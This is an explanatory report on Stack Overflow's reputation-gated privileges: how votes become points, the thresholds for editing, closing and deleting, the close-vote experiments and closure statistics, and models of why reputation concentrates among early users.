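# Reputation-gated privileges and insider control on question-and-answer sites

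## How does a user earn reputation on Stack Overflow, and what does it unlock?

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer website for computer programmers. Registered users ask and answer questions, and other users' votes on those posts add up to a public score called reputation. At set scores, a user gains what the site calls privileges, such as voting, editing other people's posts, helping to close a question so that nobody can add a new answer, and eventually helping to delete it. The full list of privileges, ordered by the reputation each requires, is the privilege ladder, and restricting an action to users above some score is reputation gating. As of April 2023, the site had more than 20 million registered users, 24 million questions and 35 million answers (Jiang, 2025, *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*).

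Two programmers with popular blogs founded Stack Overflow. Jeff Atwood announced it in Coding Horror's *Introducing Stackoverflow.com* as a small company he was starting with Joel Spolsky, who ran the software firm Fog Creek. The site opened to the public on 15 September 2008, after a five-week trial with a few hundred developers. Spolsky acknowledged in Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008) that Atwood and two friends, Geoff Dalgas and Jarrod Dixon, did most of the building. Spolsky thought the programming was the easy part. He believed a new site would fail without enough good developers to answer its questions, and he counted on readers of the two blogs to fill it on the first day.

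His launch post also set out a plan in which each question would appear only once, like an encyclopedia article about one very narrow problem. Users propose answers, readers vote them up or down, and the site lists them by votes. The asker may mark one as accepted. Voting scrambles the order of the replies, which leaves no room for conversation. Instead, users with a little reputation edit the question and the answers until a clean pair is left for the next person who arrives from a search engine. The plan therefore depended from the start on letting these users change what others had written.

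In 2010 the founders extended the model to other subjects. They had been selling the software as a hosted product, with disappointing results. In Joel on Software's *Stack Exchange 2.0* (2010), Spolsky announced that new sites would be free and that communities would create them. The resulting network, Stack Exchange, had more than 170 sites by the end of 2021. Users have a separate reputation score on each site.

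### How votes turn into points

Stack Overflow's first reputation system was very simple, and most of it survives. Spolsky recalls in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* that an answer's author gained 10 points for an upvote and lost 2 for a downvote, and that the downvoter lost 1 so that nobody would downvote lightly.

| Event | Effect on reputation | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on an answer | +10 to its author | None since 2008 |
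| Upvote on a question | +10 to its author | +10 at launch, +5 from March 2010, +10 again from 13 November 2019 |
| Asker accepts an answer | +15 to the answer's author | |
| Downvote on a post | −2 to its author | |
| Casting a downvote on an answer | −1 to the voter | |
| Bounty (points a user offers for a good answer) | The winner gains the bounty, the giver pays it | |
| Association bonus | +100 on a user's linked accounts after reaching 200 on any one site | |
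| Daily cap | At most 200 points a day from upvotes | Bounties, accepted answers and association bonuses do not count toward it |

Jiang puts the voter's cost for a downvote at 2 points, but Spolsky and the company's own notices both give 1.

The value of a question upvote is the one large change, and the company has made it twice in opposite directions. It explained the cut in Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010): answers are worth more than questions, askers already get their reward in the form of answers, and a few people had built sizable scores on a trickle of votes for hundreds or even thousands of questions. Nine years later it took the cut back. A good question is hard to write, ran the argument in Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019), and the site had been paying answerers at a higher rate. (The later post places the cut three years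 after launch. The notice itself dates from March 2010, about eighteen months after.)

Both changes applied retroactively to every vote since 2008. The company expected the second to raise the scores of about 2.4 million people on Stack Overflow, and some of them gained new privileges immediately because privileges depend on score. Someone with 400 upvotes on questions and no other points went from 2,000 to 4,000 points without doing anything new, which was enough to vote to close other people's questions. The company evidently expected this, because it asked the newly privileged users to coach struggling askers gently.

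The daily cap limits points from upvotes, not the day's net gain, as a user explained on the Stack Exchange site for mathematics. Twenty-five upvotes on answers in one day bring 200 points, not 250, but an accepted answer still adds 15. When somebody on the role-playing games site asked what the cap was for, a moderator joked that it was there "to keep lippy noobs in check". The leading reply was that it gives moderators time to catch automated accounts before they reach trusted levels, and that it slows down very active or lucky users.

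### The privilege ladder

Jiang counts 25 thresholds, twelve at or below 200 points and thirteen between 250 and 25,000. The table leaves out the minor ones. Its figures come from an older list on Stack Exchange's Meta, where users, moderators and staff discuss how to run the network. "Public beta" is the trial phase of a new site.

| Reputation on Stack Overflow | Power | Threshold in public beta | Relaxed since 2025 |
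|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Upvote; flag a post for moderators' attention | 15 | Upvoting partly: newcomers get some "free votes" |
| 20 | Take part in public chat | 20 | Yes: open to all registered users from early 2026 |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's post | 50 | Yes: open to all registered users from October 2025 |
| 75 | Offer a bounty | 75 | |
| 125 | Downvote | 125 | Partly: "free votes" |
| 500 | Review first posts by new users | 350 | |
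| 1,000 | See upvotes and downvotes separately | 750 | |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review | 1,000 | |
| 3,000 | Vote to close and reopen questions | 500 | |
| 10,000 | Moderator tools: see deleted posts, vote to delete closed questions | 2,000 | |
| 15,000 | Protect a question from answers by the newest accounts | 3,500 | |
| 20,000 | Trusted user: vote to delete answers with negative scores | 4,000 | |
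| 25,000 | See site traffic statistics | 5,000 | |

The company's recent announcements confirm the lower reputation thresholds as they stood before it lifted them: 50 for comments in Stack Overflow's *A new look for comments* (2025), 15 for upvotes and 125 for downvotes in the announcement of free votes (Stack Overflow, 2025), and 20 for chat in the announcement abolishing that threshold (Stack Overflow, 2026). *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) still gives 2,000 for direct editing. The figures for closing and deleting come from older documents, which agree with one another. A table the company published in October 2010 already listed 2,000 for editing, 3,000 for closing and 10,000 for moderator tools.

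The recent changes therefore affect the privileges that require the least reputation. In its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow argued that reputation requirements had once been a practical defence against spam but now worked against an open site. It applied this argument to commenting and voting, and none of these announcements lowers the reputation needed for editing, closing or deleting.

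Newer sites have lower thresholds because hardly anyone on a young site has 3,000 points. According to Stack Overflow's *When Will My Site Graduate?* (2010), thresholds rose to the normal level when a site left beta, and a site that left too early could have no one to run it. Web Applications, a site about online software, could no longer close questions by community vote, and its moderators had to police it alone. People who had held a power under the old thresholds lost it at once if their score fell short of the new one.

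In 2010, Stack Exchange decided to keep sites in beta until enough of their users had earned high reputation. It rejected intermediate thresholds because it thought a site that needed them was not ready to leave beta. In December 2021, however, it announced that 59 sites would leave beta and keep their lowered thresholds permanently, as 29 others had done in 2019. On those sites, users need a sixth as much reputation to vote to close a question as they do on Stack Overflow.

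### One account's climb

A new user who only writes answers, and receives only upvotes on them, can upvote other users' posts after two upvotes and downvote after thirteen. Commenting used to require five. A user can receive thirteen upvotes in an afternoon.

Later privileges are spaced further apart. A user needs 200 upvotes to edit posts without review. Until then, they can only suggest edits, each of which generally needs approval from two reviewers. Voting to close questions takes 300 upvotes, moderator tools 1,000, and trusted-user status 2,000. Because of the daily cap of 200 points, earning the 3,000 points needed to vote to close takes at least 15 days through upvotes alone, and earning the 20,000 needed for trusted-user status takes at least 100.

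Acceptances make reputation much faster to earn. An answer that gets one upvote and the asker's acceptance is worth 25 points, so 120 such answers reach 3,000. Jiang's data give a rough idea of how typical such an answer is. They cover 12,182 people who had recently posted an answer on Stack Overflow, a group chosen to include many new and less active users. Their answers had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 0.78. At that rate, 300 upvotes, worth 3,000 points, would take about 385 answers. Dividing the group's average reputation (304 points) by its average number of answers (18) gives a lower estimate, with nearly 17 points per answer and so about 180 answers to reach 3,000. This second estimate includes acceptances and points from questions, and the most prolific members weigh more heavily in it, so an ordinary answerer probably needs somewhere between 180 and 385 answers. The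 median member of the group had written four answers and had 51 points.

Reputation points do not expire under the scoring rules, so an upvote from 2008 still counts in full toward the power to close a question today.

### Why the founders tied power to points

Spolsky traces the reputation score to two older discussion sites. Reddit displayed a number called karma after each user's name, but it had no effect. Slashdot used karma to decide who could post and moderate, but told its users not to care about the number. Stack Overflow combined the two approaches by displaying the score and using it to grant privileges.

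Atwood explained the reasoning for reputation-gated privileges in Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation*, which he first published in 2009 and the company has since revised. He started from the idea of self-government. The site's first list of frequently asked questions, from mid-2008, had promised users that they would run the site once they earned reputation. It defined reputation as a "(very) rough measurement" of how much the community trusts a person, earned by convincing others that they know what they are talking about. Votes on answers show that somebody knows about programming, but the privileges give that person authority over how other people ask and write. Atwood's hedge, "very rough", suggests he knew the match was loose, but he did not argue for it further.

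Atwood's other reason was scale. He wanted to divide moderation into thousands of tiny tasks done by ordinary users, so that the few moderators would only handle exceptions. By 2013, the site was receiving over 7,000 questions and 11,000 answers a day (Stack Overflow, 2013), more than a handful of volunteers could have read. That is a strong reason to share the work widely, but it doesn't by itself show that a score is the right way to choose who shares in it.

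At first, Stack Overflow did not notify users when they crossed a reputation threshold. One member complained that users often began using their new powers in well-meant ways that the site discouraged. In 2010, with *Membership Has Its Privileges*, the company added a page explaining each privilege and a congratulatory message pointing users to it.

That message is also a reward, and the ladder might work as a lure as well as a test. Jiang tried to separate the two motives with an experiment. Over 132 days from August 2023, Jiang gave one anonymous upvote to a recent answer by each of 6,024 randomly chosen users and none to a control group of 6,158. Within three weeks 30.5 percent of the first group had written another answer, against 26.1 percent of the second. Jiang then fitted a model in which a user's satisfaction is

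$$U = \gamma R + \varphi\, q(R)$$

where $R$ is reputation, $q(R)$ is the number of privileges it has unlocked, and $\gamma$ and $\varphi$ measure how much the user cares about each. Simulating the site with $\varphi$ set to zero left the share of people willing to contribute at 84 percent of its normal level. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead cut it to 26 percent.

So most people in the sample seem to answer questions for the recognition, with the privileges as a modest extra incentive. But the result is weak evidence about how much the higher privileges motivate people, because the model counts commenting and closing questions equally, and few people in the sample had close to 3,000 points.

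### High-reputation users, elected moderators and staff

Complaints about "the mods" on Stack Overflow are often about people who are not moderators. Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018) explains that outsiders mistake users with high scores for moderators because those users can do things that only moderators could do on other websites. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) makes a similar mistake when it describes users who rise to "Admin" positions as their reputation grows and can then close questions. Users can't earn any such position through reputation.

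Staff are the company's employees. They write the software, set the point values and thresholds, decide when a site leaves beta, and organise the moderator elections, including 69 in 2021. Their authority comes from the company rather than from reputation, though users sometimes join the staff. In 2013, for example, Tim Post, a veteran Stack Overflow moderator, stepped down to become a community manager at the company.

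Elected moderators are volunteers. Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, describes them as users whom the community chose for patience and fairness as well as knowledge. Young sites have provisional moderators, whom the company may appoint. Moderators have a diamond next to their names. Their votes are binding, so one moderator can close or delete a post that would otherwise need votes from several users. They can also lock posts and suspend or delete accounts. In *Extracting expert knowledge, schools of moderation, and StackExchange*, a moderator interviewed by Karlsson adds that they can look up private contact details, mainly to catch people using several accounts or evading a ban.

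No amount of reputation makes a user a moderator, but users need a minimum amount to run or vote in moderator elections. When Stack Overflow first asked for nominations, its only moderators were the two founders and the two developers who had built the site with them. Candidates needed about 7,000 points and voters needed 200. The older list on Meta lists the requirements for Stack Overflow as 3,000 points plus certain badges to run, and 150 points to vote.

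Atwood advised moderators to do as little as possible. By 2018 the network had more than 600 moderators, many of whom gave over ten hours a week. The revised theory dealt mostly with the trust, support, agency, accountability and autonomy that the company owed them in return. It included an admission that the company had fallen short of these "plenty of times".

High-reputation users are everyone else with enough reputation to edit, close or delete posts. They are not elected and sign no agreement, and closing or deleting a post normally takes votes from several of them. They still do much of the everyday work. In one 30-day period in early 2013, 17,434 posts that had been voted or flagged for closure were closed through Stack Overflow's review system for experienced users, and 3,308 were left open.

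## How does a question get closed, and who decides?

Closing a question on Stack Overflow normally takes three votes, and reopening it takes three more. While it is closed, people can still edit the question, comment on it and vote on its existing answers.

### From the first vote to deletion

If a beginner pastes in two hundred lines of code and asks why the program crashes, a user with at least 3,000 points who thinks the question doesn't belong on the site can click "close" and pick a reason from a menu. Users with fewer points can only flag it. Either step puts the question in the close queue, where users with the closing privilege review pending cases and vote to close each question or leave it open. They can also vote from the question's own page. The third vote to close a question closes it, and a notice giving the reason appears with the question. If it doesn't get three votes to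 close, the existing ones eventually expire.

Elected moderators can close a question alone. Since 2014, users with a gold badge in a tag (a subject label such as "python") have also been able to close questions under that tag as duplicates, and reopen them, on their own. To earn the badge, a user needs at least 200 answers in the tag with a combined score of 1,000. This test is narrower than reputation and suits the task better, because it takes knowledge of the subject to see that two very differently worded questions have the same answer.

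An asker can try to get a closed question reopened by editing it. According to Stack Overflow's *How do I use the Reopen votes queue?*, a help page for the company's Teams product, a closed question enters the reopen queue after one reopen vote or a significant edit that addresses the reason for closing. Askers can also vote to reopen their own questions once they have 250 reputation, well before they can vote to reopen anyone else's.

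A question that stays closed may be deleted, which removes it from search results. *Chaff from the Wheat* (Correa and Sureka, 2014) describes the deletion rules at the time. Users with 10,000 points could delete a question with three to ten votes, and questions with more answers and upvotes needed more votes. Askers could delete their own question if it had no answers, or only one answer without upvotes. Software also deletes a closed question after nine days, unless it is a duplicate, if nobody has edited it or voted to reopen it and it has no positive score and no accepted or upvoted answer. The beginner in the example therefore has nine days to repair the question.

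### The reasons for closing

People who close a question have always had to choose a reason from a short list, which the company rewrote in June 2013. The old and new reasons in each row below correspond only roughly.

| Until June 2013 | From June 2013 | Recent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Duplicate, which must point to an answered question | Duplicate |
| Off topic | Off-topic, with a list of reasons specific to each site | Off-topic |
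| Not a real question | Unclear what you're asking; too broad | Needs details or clarity; needs more focus |
| Not constructive | Primarily opinion-based | Opinion-based |
| Too localized | Abolished, with its useful cases moved to the off-topic list | |

In *The War of the Closes* (2013), Stack Overflow conceded that its old reasons for closing questions made sense to experienced users but explained very little to askers. For example, someone who asked which router to buy would be told that the question was likely to provoke debate and extended discussion. The company also admitted a more serious fault, that the intended cycle of askers improving closed questions and voters reopening them "almost never happened" because nobody could tell when a question had improved. From then on, the site labelled newly closed questions "on hold" for five days, and any meaningful edit by the author during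 that time automatically sent the question to the reopen queue.

One of these reasons, that a question is opinion-based, has recently become a much weaker ground for closure. For most of Stack Overflow's history, three or five voters could close a question for inviting recommendations or personal experience. On 19 February 2026 the site opened an experiment with opinion-based questions to all users, and it now welcomes both in any question or answer (Stack Overflow, 2026).

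### One vote, three, five, and three again

At first, a single Stack Overflow user with 3,000 points could close any question, and another could reopen it, over and over. A user named Mike Stone argued by email that people were closing questions only because they didn't see the connection to programming. Jeff Atwood defended the rule, then gave way. *I Move to Close This Question* announced that from 31 December 2008, closing or reopening a question would take three votes. The company later raised the number to five, which became the default across the network.

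The number matters more than it may seem to, because the vote is not a majority vote. A reviewer who prefers to leave a question open does not cancel a vote to close it. If $N$ qualified users see an acceptable question, each has probability $p$ of wrongly voting to close it, and closing takes $k$ votes, the chance that it closes is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

Suppose 50 people view a question that should stay open, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly voting to close it (figures chosen only for illustration). The chance that the question gets closed is 0.3 percent when closing takes five votes and 7.8 percent when it takes three. A user of the network's site about inventing fictional worlds similarly argued that under a three-vote rule, an asker has to satisfy the strictest three people who happen to be online.

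The formula assumes that voters decide independently, but on Stack Overflow they can see the votes already cast. *Make the Right / Positive Things Easier to Do than Wrong / Negative Things* (2018), a blog post by someone who had run a question-and-answer forum for more than ten years, argues that some users just follow earlier votes. It proposes hiding those votes so that all five voters would form their own opinions.

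The company had other worries, chiefly that votes were going to waste. In August 2019 it lowered the number of votes needed to close or reopen a question on Stack Overflow from five to three for thirty days, and compared the month with the periods before and after. The aim was to increase efficiency, which Risdal, reporting for the company in *Experiment results*, defined as the likelihood that a question with one close vote ends up closed. Efficiency rose, as did the equivalent measure for reopening. About the same number of questions attracted a first close vote, but more were closed, and the number reopened grew by a larger proportion. More people took part in reviewing, mainly in reviews for reopening.

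Two side effects were less welcome. Questions closed at least twice rose from 100 in the previous thirty days to 188, and questions closed without an agreed reason rose from 49 to 560. Risdal was more concerned about the second increase than the first, which was small for a site that closes thousands of questions a month. When three voters pick three different reasons, the asker doesn't know what to fix, and a fourth and fifth vote would often have settled the matter. She wrote that before lowering the threshold permanently, the company wanted a rule requiring voters to agree on a reason.

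The change almost certainly made closing more efficient, since a question that would have stalled at three or four votes now closes. The other conclusions are less certain. The rule changed for all of Stack Overflow at once, so its effect can't be separated from whatever else differed about August. The company had announced the trial on Meta, and the attention may have led to the extra reviewing. Thirty days is also a short time for voters to form new habits, and the counts don't show whether the additional closures were correct. Randomly assigning each new question to a three-vote or a five-vote rule during the same month would have controlled for other differences in August, and judging a sample of the closed questions afterwards would have tested whether the closures were correct.

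An earlier trial suggests that the Stack Overflow result may not apply to other sites. For a month in late 2015, the company made the same change on its software engineering site. The share of new questions that were closed rose from 59 percent in the month before to 73 percent. Reopening also increased, and questions were typically closed sooner, but the company decided that the rise in closures made the change impractical there. The results may have differed because closers on that site objected to most questions. More questions may therefore have already been collecting three or four votes, enough to close them under the lower threshold.

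On Stack Overflow the three-vote rule became permanent, apparently by the end of 2019. Elsewhere the default remained five, which is still the number given in *View close votes*, a help page on Stack Exchange's site for the publishing software Joomla. Sites could ask for three, but the company made the decision. The Server Fault user who posted *Close/reopen vote threshold from 5 to 3* asked for an update three times in four months. In 2021 the company began a 45-day trial on about a dozen sites. It acknowledged then that many sites had relied on moderators for closures far more than it had realised, and that on some other sites a large share of queued questions expired without review.

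### How many questions close, and how many vanish

In 2013, Correa and Sureka made the first detailed count of closed questions on Stack Overflow, using the database copies that the site periodically publishes. Two later studies allow the same calculation.

| Questions posted from August 2008 to | Questions in the data | Closed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 (Correa and Sureka's first study) | 3.4 million | 102,993 | 3.0% |
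| June 2013 (Correa and Sureka) | 5.1 million | 254,446 | 5.0% |
| June 2019 (Arora and colleagues) | 17.7 million | 847,721 | 4.8% |

The last row comes from *Ask It Right!*, for which Arora, Goyal and colleagues built a program to predict closure. The number of closed questions more than doubled in the ten months between the first two rows, rising by about 15,000 a month. The jump looks real because review closed a similar number, 17,434, in one month of early 2013. Within the first study's period, the closed share fell from 3.8 percent of the questions asked in 2008 to 1.5 percent for 2009, then rose back to 3.8 percent for 2012. Around that time, the company sponsored a public contest to predict closures. *Skill over Scale* (2023), which reuses the contest's data, puts the rate for new questions at about 6 percent.

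All these shares are too low, because the published copies leave out deleted questions, many of which had been closed first. In their second study, Correa and Sureka compared 24 successive copies to find questions that had disappeared. They found 270,604, an average of about 8 percent of the questions asked each month. This is a minimum, because the method misses any question posted and deleted between two copies.

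Only 36,376 of these deleted questions, about 13 percent, had been closed, although Atwood had called closing a step toward deletion. (The paper gives 14.38 percent because it leaves unedited questions out of the total.) Askers had deleted 33,330 themselves. Correa and Sureka suggest they were protecting their reputation, because these askers had posted more than the others and deleted sooner. That is plausible, but someone who had found the answer or noticed a silly mistake would behave in much the same way.

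The paper attributes the other 237,163 deletions to moderators and concludes that they do most of the deletion work, which is probably an overstatement. About 77 percent of the deleted questions had never received a delete vote, and the paper notes that the site also deletes dormant questions. Clean-up software could therefore be responsible for much of what the paper counts as moderators' work. Among the questions that did receive delete votes, half waited more than 164 days for the first one.

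Reopening is much rarer than either, although good figures for Stack Overflow are hard to find. On the software engineering site, between 0.9 and 3.3 percent of questions were reopened in each of the twelve months before the 2015 trial, and 4.9 percent during it. Deletions are reversed even less often. Correa and Sureka found 814 questions that were restored after someone other than the author had deleted them, roughly one for every 290 that stayed deleted. The median time to restore one was 29 seconds, which suggests that most of these deletions were accidental.

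### Who casts the votes

Risdal says "a very small group of people" takes part in closing, reopening and reviewing, but she gives no number. One would not be hard to get, since the public data identify the voters on each completed closure, but Correa and Sureka counted votes per question, not per user.

Their first study shows how much of the closing moderators did. Of the 102,993 closed questions, 27 percent closed on a single vote and just over half took the full five. A few of the single votes must date from 2008, when any user with 3,000 points could close a question alone. At least one moderator voted on 45 percent of the closed questions, at a time when Stack Overflow had 16 moderators. The moderators' share of closures was growing relative to that of ordinary high-reputation users. Moderators were most involved in the categories that call for judgment, "not constructive" and "too localized",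 while other voters concentrated on duplicates and on questions that were plainly off topic or made no sense.

Daily limits on voting do little to spread the work. At five votes each, 17,434 closures take about 87,000 votes in a month. Stack Overflow for Teams allows 24 reopen votes a day, according to its help text. If close votes had the same limit, about 120 people using all their votes every day could have cast the whole month's total. Real voters don't all do that, so the true number must be larger. It could still be tiny compared with the number of people who ask questions, and Risdal wrote that the company would prefer a more diverse group.

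### Is there a measure of wrongful closure?

There is no accepted measure of how often questions are closed by mistake. The closest thing to an audit is in the company's 2013 announcement, which said that moderators and staff had sampled questions closed as "too localized" or "general reference" (a reason some sites used for anything a dictionary could answer) and found that a "huge percentage" of those closures were mistakes. The company gave no figure, and these were its least used closure reasons.

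The reopening rate is a poor substitute for a direct count of wrongly closed questions, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed and that three users with the same privilege agreed to undo. If the asker gives up, the mistake isn't counted, and the software may delete the question the following week.

Popularity is another possible sign that a question was wrongly closed. *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) examined 779 questions about passwords and keys left in program code. Voters had closed 52 of them, including questions with as many as 49,471 views and a score of 126. The study infers that closed questions stayed active, but it can't establish this because the site doesn't show when the views came, and most may have come before the closure. Correa and Sureka's first study likewise found that questions closed as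 subjective were popular and informative. These findings are an argument against the rule, but a popular question can still break it, so the voters may have applied it correctly.

Several research groups have trained software to predict closure or deletion, but these programs learn from voters' past decisions, so their predictions are not a neutral second opinion. Correa and Sureka's program for deleted questions was right 66 percent of the time on a sample in which half had been deleted, where guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Xia, Lo and colleagues (2016), in *It takes two to tango*, improved on an earlier method by about 9 percent on the F1 score, which combines the share of deleted questions a program catches with the share of its flagged questions that were in fact deleted. Lezina, Kuznetsov and Braslavski (2013), in *Learning to Predict Closed Questions on Stack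 Overflow*, worked on the company's contest. If voters regularly close good questions of some kind, a more accurate program will reproduce that error more faithfully. Arora and colleagues also removed every question that had ever been reopened from their closed set, which excluded the clearest cases of disagreement.

Measuring whether closures follow the written rules would require fresh judgments. Researchers could draw a random sample of closed questions for each closure reason, including deleted ones, and mix in questions that received some close votes but stayed open. They would restore each question's text as it stood at the first close vote and hide the votes, names and outcome. Several people who know the subject would then judge separately whether the question broke the rule. Their disagreements matter as much as their verdicts, because a closure that splits the judges evenly differs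 from one they all reject. For duplicates, a more direct test is whether the linked answer solves the asker's problem.

That would measure mistakes in applying the rules. To estimate how many useful answers the rules themselves prevent, the company could randomly leave open some questions that had just received their third vote to close, and count how many went on to get one.

### An answer now or a library for later

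Many disputes over closing come from a disagreement about what a question is for. The asker has a problem today. An imperfect question may still be clear to the one person who knows the answer, and closing it prevents that person from helping. Readers who find the question dull can ignore it, and voting already pushes bad answers down the page. The people who vote to close may also not know the subject. Users of the fictional-worlds site complained that a chemist, for example, would vote to close a question as a matter of opinion without knowing that linguists had studied it for decades. For this reason, some of them wanted closing to take more votes than reopening.

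Active closers, who often call themselves curators, are defending Spolsky's original plan of one page per problem. If the same problem appears on forty pages, later readers find forty partial answers, and a correction to one leaves the rest uncorrected. The people able to answer hard questions also have limited patience, and the company argued in 2013 that closing questions keeps these experts on the site. The best argument for closing quickly is that it also helps the asker. Risdal wanted faster closures so that questions that were going to close anyway would do so before they collected downvotes and discouraging comments.

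The curators' case is strongest for duplicates, where a good link gives the asker an answer at once, and for questions too unclear for anyone to answer. It is weaker for broad or opinion-based questions, which people can and do answer. Voters on Stack Overflow seem to have been slower to close these. Among questions that eventually closed, Arora and colleagues found that about 42 percent of the opinion-based ones were still open to answers from anyone after 100 hours, against 22 percent of the unclear ones. They take this as a sign that the community tolerates some discussion, but it may only mean that three or five people take longer to agree that a question is opinion-based than that it is unclear.

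## Why does reputation gather in the hands of a few early users?

Very few Stack Overflow users have the site's higher privileges. In August 2012, 2,660 of its 1,178,206 registered users (0.23 percent) had the 10,000 points needed for moderator tools, according to *What percentage of Stack Overflow users have over 10,000 rep?* (2010), a discussion on Meta. Users there also reported about 600 such people in May 2010 and 8,823 in January 2016. The 0.23 percent figure exaggerates how exclusive the group is, because many registered users never take part. One commenter in 2010 guessed that about half of all accounts had a single point, the starting score.

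By a rough estimate, about 30,000 people had the 3,000 points needed to vote to close in March 2017. Wang, German and colleagues, in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, counted 93,053 users that month who had at least 1,000 points and had been members for more than a year. Perhaps 10,000 people had over 10,000 points by then. The estimate assumes that the number of users shrinks by the same factor each time the score triples.

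Reputation on Stack Overflow was unevenly distributed early on. In April 2009, seven months after the launch, a user named John Cook found that 15,219 people had fewer than 100 points and only 2,494 had between 100 and 200 (Stack Overflow, 2009). The top 1 percent had at least 4,800 points, and the leader had 38,700.

In *From Asking to Answering*, Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020) found that the top tenth of users in each of the 25 most used programming tags held between 77 percent (Ajax) and 89 percent (C++ and Python) of the tag's reputation. Nobody seems to have published the share held by the top 1 percent across the whole site, or the site's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. But if the top fraction $p$ of users in a tag hold a share $s$ of its reputation, the tag's Gini coefficient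 is at least $s - p$, which is 0.67 for Ajax and 0.79 for Python.

Inequality of this kind doesn't mean a site is failing. *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (2022) used its own measure of reputation to compare smaller sites on the network that are still active with others that closed. Except in astronomy, the surviving sites were more unequal than the closed ones on every day of their first six months.

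Evidence on when the leaders joined is thinner. *A preliminary analysis of 200 stackoverflow users with the highest reputation*, one person's exercise with public data from 2023, covers only top users who give a location. They opened their accounts an average of 12.4 years before their latest visit, which puts the average joining date no later than mid-2011, within three years of the launch. The analysis presents the 12.4 years as the time it takes to reach the top 200, but the figure measures only how long these people kept using their accounts. The shortest span was about four years, so at least one of them rose quickly. Jon Skeet, the first user to reach a million points, joined in 2008, and according to Stack Overflow (2022), VonC, another million-point user, has been on the site since the trial phase.

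### How a small lead grows

One explanation is cumulative advantage, a process in which those who already have more of something gain further amounts faster. In a simple model, readers cast votes one at a time, and the chance that the next vote goes to post $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{k_i + a}{\sum_j (k_j + a)}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of votes the post already has and $a$ is a positive constant that gives posts without votes a chance. When $a$ is large, past votes hardly matter.

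Suppose two equally good answers compete, $a$ is 1, and one of them happens to get the first three votes. Its chance of getting the next vote is 4 in 5. Later votes move that chance up or down, but its average stays the same, so the answer gets an average of 80 of the next 100 votes. Its lead grows from 3 votes to an average of 63. With $a = 10$, the same start would produce an average lead of about 16.

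If both answers start with no votes and $a$ is 1, the model is a Pólya urn. The first answer's eventual share of the votes is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so in half of all runs, one of the two identical answers ends up with more than three quarters of the votes.

On a real site new posts keep arriving. If they arrive at a steady rate, and readers cast $m$ votes for every new post, then a post that appeared at time $s$ can expect, by time $t$, about

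$$k(t) = a\left[\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{m/(m+a)} - 1\right]$$

votes. Take $m = 4$ and $a = 1$, and look at the site after 16 years. A post from the end of year 1 has about 8 votes, and an equally good post from the end of year 8 has about 0.7. The older post has been there less than twice as long and has eleven times as many votes.

The model can produce the inequality seen on Stack Overflow, but so can differences in talent. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) proved in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that records over time alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If each post has a fixed quality, a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random, and gets each vote with that probability regardless of earlier votes, the resulting sequences of votes have exactly the same probabilities as those from the Pólya urn. The proof extends to every model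 in which people or posts differ in some fixed way. Each is matched by a model that gives the same probabilities but in which everyone starts equal and early luck creates the differences. To tell which process is at work, researchers need other information, such as who got an early lead by chance.

### Where the early lead comes from

Early users of Stack Overflow had four advantages, and only one of them depends on voters following other voters.

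Early users found the common questions unanswered. Every beginner eventually needs to know how to reverse a list or read a file, and under Spolsky's plan each question appears only once. A later user who knows just as much finds it already answered. If somebody asks it again, voters close the new question as a duplicate and link it to the old page, which probably brings the old answers more readers and votes.

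Old answers also keep collecting votes for as long as people search for the problem. An answer that gains two upvotes a month earns its author 240 points a year. After 12.5 years it has earned 3,000 points, enough for the author to vote to close other people's questions without having written anything else. Someone who posted the same answer ten years later and gained votes at the same rate would have only 600 points from it by then, purely because of the later date.

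Real users get much of their reputation from a few answers. Among those Wang and colleagues studied, the median user had written 60 answers. A user's best answer typically supplied 12 percent of their reputation and their best five supplied 29 percent, while 35 percent of answers earned nothing. One famous answer had 27,928 upvotes, which would be worth about 279,000 points without the daily cap. Only 105 users on the site had more reputation than that.

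A visible score is also an advantage if it attracts more votes. Stack Overflow shows the votes on each answer and has traditionally listed the highest-scoring answers first, so more people read them.

Finally, reputation does not expire. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (2016) measured inequality among editors on Wikipedia and its sister projects, counting an editor's recent edits as income and all edits to date as wealth. Income became more equal over time, but wealth stayed as unequal as before. Stack Overflow grants privileges based on accumulated reputation, which is the equivalent of wealth.

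The daily cap on reputation counteracts this concentration, especially at the very top. By early 2018, Jon Skeet's 34,077 answers had received 374,173 upvotes. At 10 points each, these would have been worth 3.7 million points, but he had only just passed one million. The cap must account for most of the difference. But it doesn't limit the points from an answer that gains two votes a month, and most people's old answers are more like that.

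### What experiments on early votes found

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same music market several times in parallel. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

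Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose without seeing the counts, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. The best songs (judged by their popularity among the people who saw no counts) rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, success became even more unequal and less predictable. The ordered list more closely resembles a page of answers sorted by votes.

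*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later music experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the true popularity ranking. Later downloads bore out the false rank of most songs, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

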